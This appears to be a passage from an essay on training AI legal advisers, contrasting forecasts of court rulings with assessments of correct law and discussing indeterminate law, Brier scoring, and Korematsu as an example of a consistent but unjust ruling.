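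Developers could ask the model for two separate answers. One would forecast the ruling, and the other would assess how a competent court should rule, using only reasons that a court could properly state. Trainers could then change a fact that the law treats as irrelevant, such as whether the driver is likeable. The forecast may change, because real judges may care about that fact, but the assessment should stay the same. If the model gives the company a 60 percent chance of winning before its assigned judge and a 20 percent chance on a correct reading of the law, the company learns that it would be relying on the judge to make a mistake.

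Somebody still has to decide which facts are irrelevant. A parent's warmth is irrelevant to a debt dispute but may matter a great deal in a custody case. Experts could specify these facts for each area of law, though they would sometimes disagree for the same reasons judges do.

### Unsettled law

None of these repairs provides a correct answer when the law may not contain one. O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish cases in which the law is hard to discern from cases in which it is indeterminate. Hart thought that general words have a core of clear meaning and uncertain edges, and that a judge deciding a case at the edges has to make a choice the existing law doesn't dictate. On that view, an AI asked about a new kind of delivery app can't know the law before the court rules, because part of it doesn't exist yet. Dworkin thought that there is nearly always a best answer, which the AI could find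 or miss.

Trainers don't have to settle this debate, but they should not treat the eventual ruling as proof that one side was right all along. A forecast of 50 percent is a good response to a question that could go either way, and the company might then ask the labor agency for guidance or choose safer terms. The same forecast can come from a model that doesn't know the settled law, in which case the company should consult a better adviser. It can also reflect a court whose judges are equally divided between two firm views, in which case the company may want to know which judge it would face. The forecast gets the same Brier score in all three situations, so trainers would have to check separately whether the model can tell them apart.

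### Rulings that are consistent and unjust

When courts agree on an unjust result, the repairs do almost nothing to correct it. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, an American citizen, for staying in an area from which the army had excluded everyone of Japanese ancestry. The Court had unanimously upheld a curfew for Japanese Americans the year before, so a forecaster had good reason to expect this result. Averaging over the justices gives the same answer, since they voted 6–3. Giving the highest court extra weight strengthens that prediction, and the majority opinion provides legal reasons for a model to imitate.

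In 2018, the Supreme Court described *Korematsu* as "gravely wrong the day it was decided". That statement makes no sense if the law in 1944 was only a prediction of what the Court would do. Dworkin could argue that the best interpretation of the Constitution already prohibited the exclusion. Hart could accept that the justices misread the Constitution, but he would separately insist that a rule can be valid law and still be too wicked to obey.

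On Dworkin's view, an AI agent ordered to carry out the exclusion could refuse because the order was unlawful. On Hart's view, the agent might have to conclude that the order was lawful and refuse on moral grounds, which would require a source of values other than law. An agent trained only to match rulings would have been rewarded for predicting that the Court would uphold the conviction, and that training would have given it no reason to refuse.
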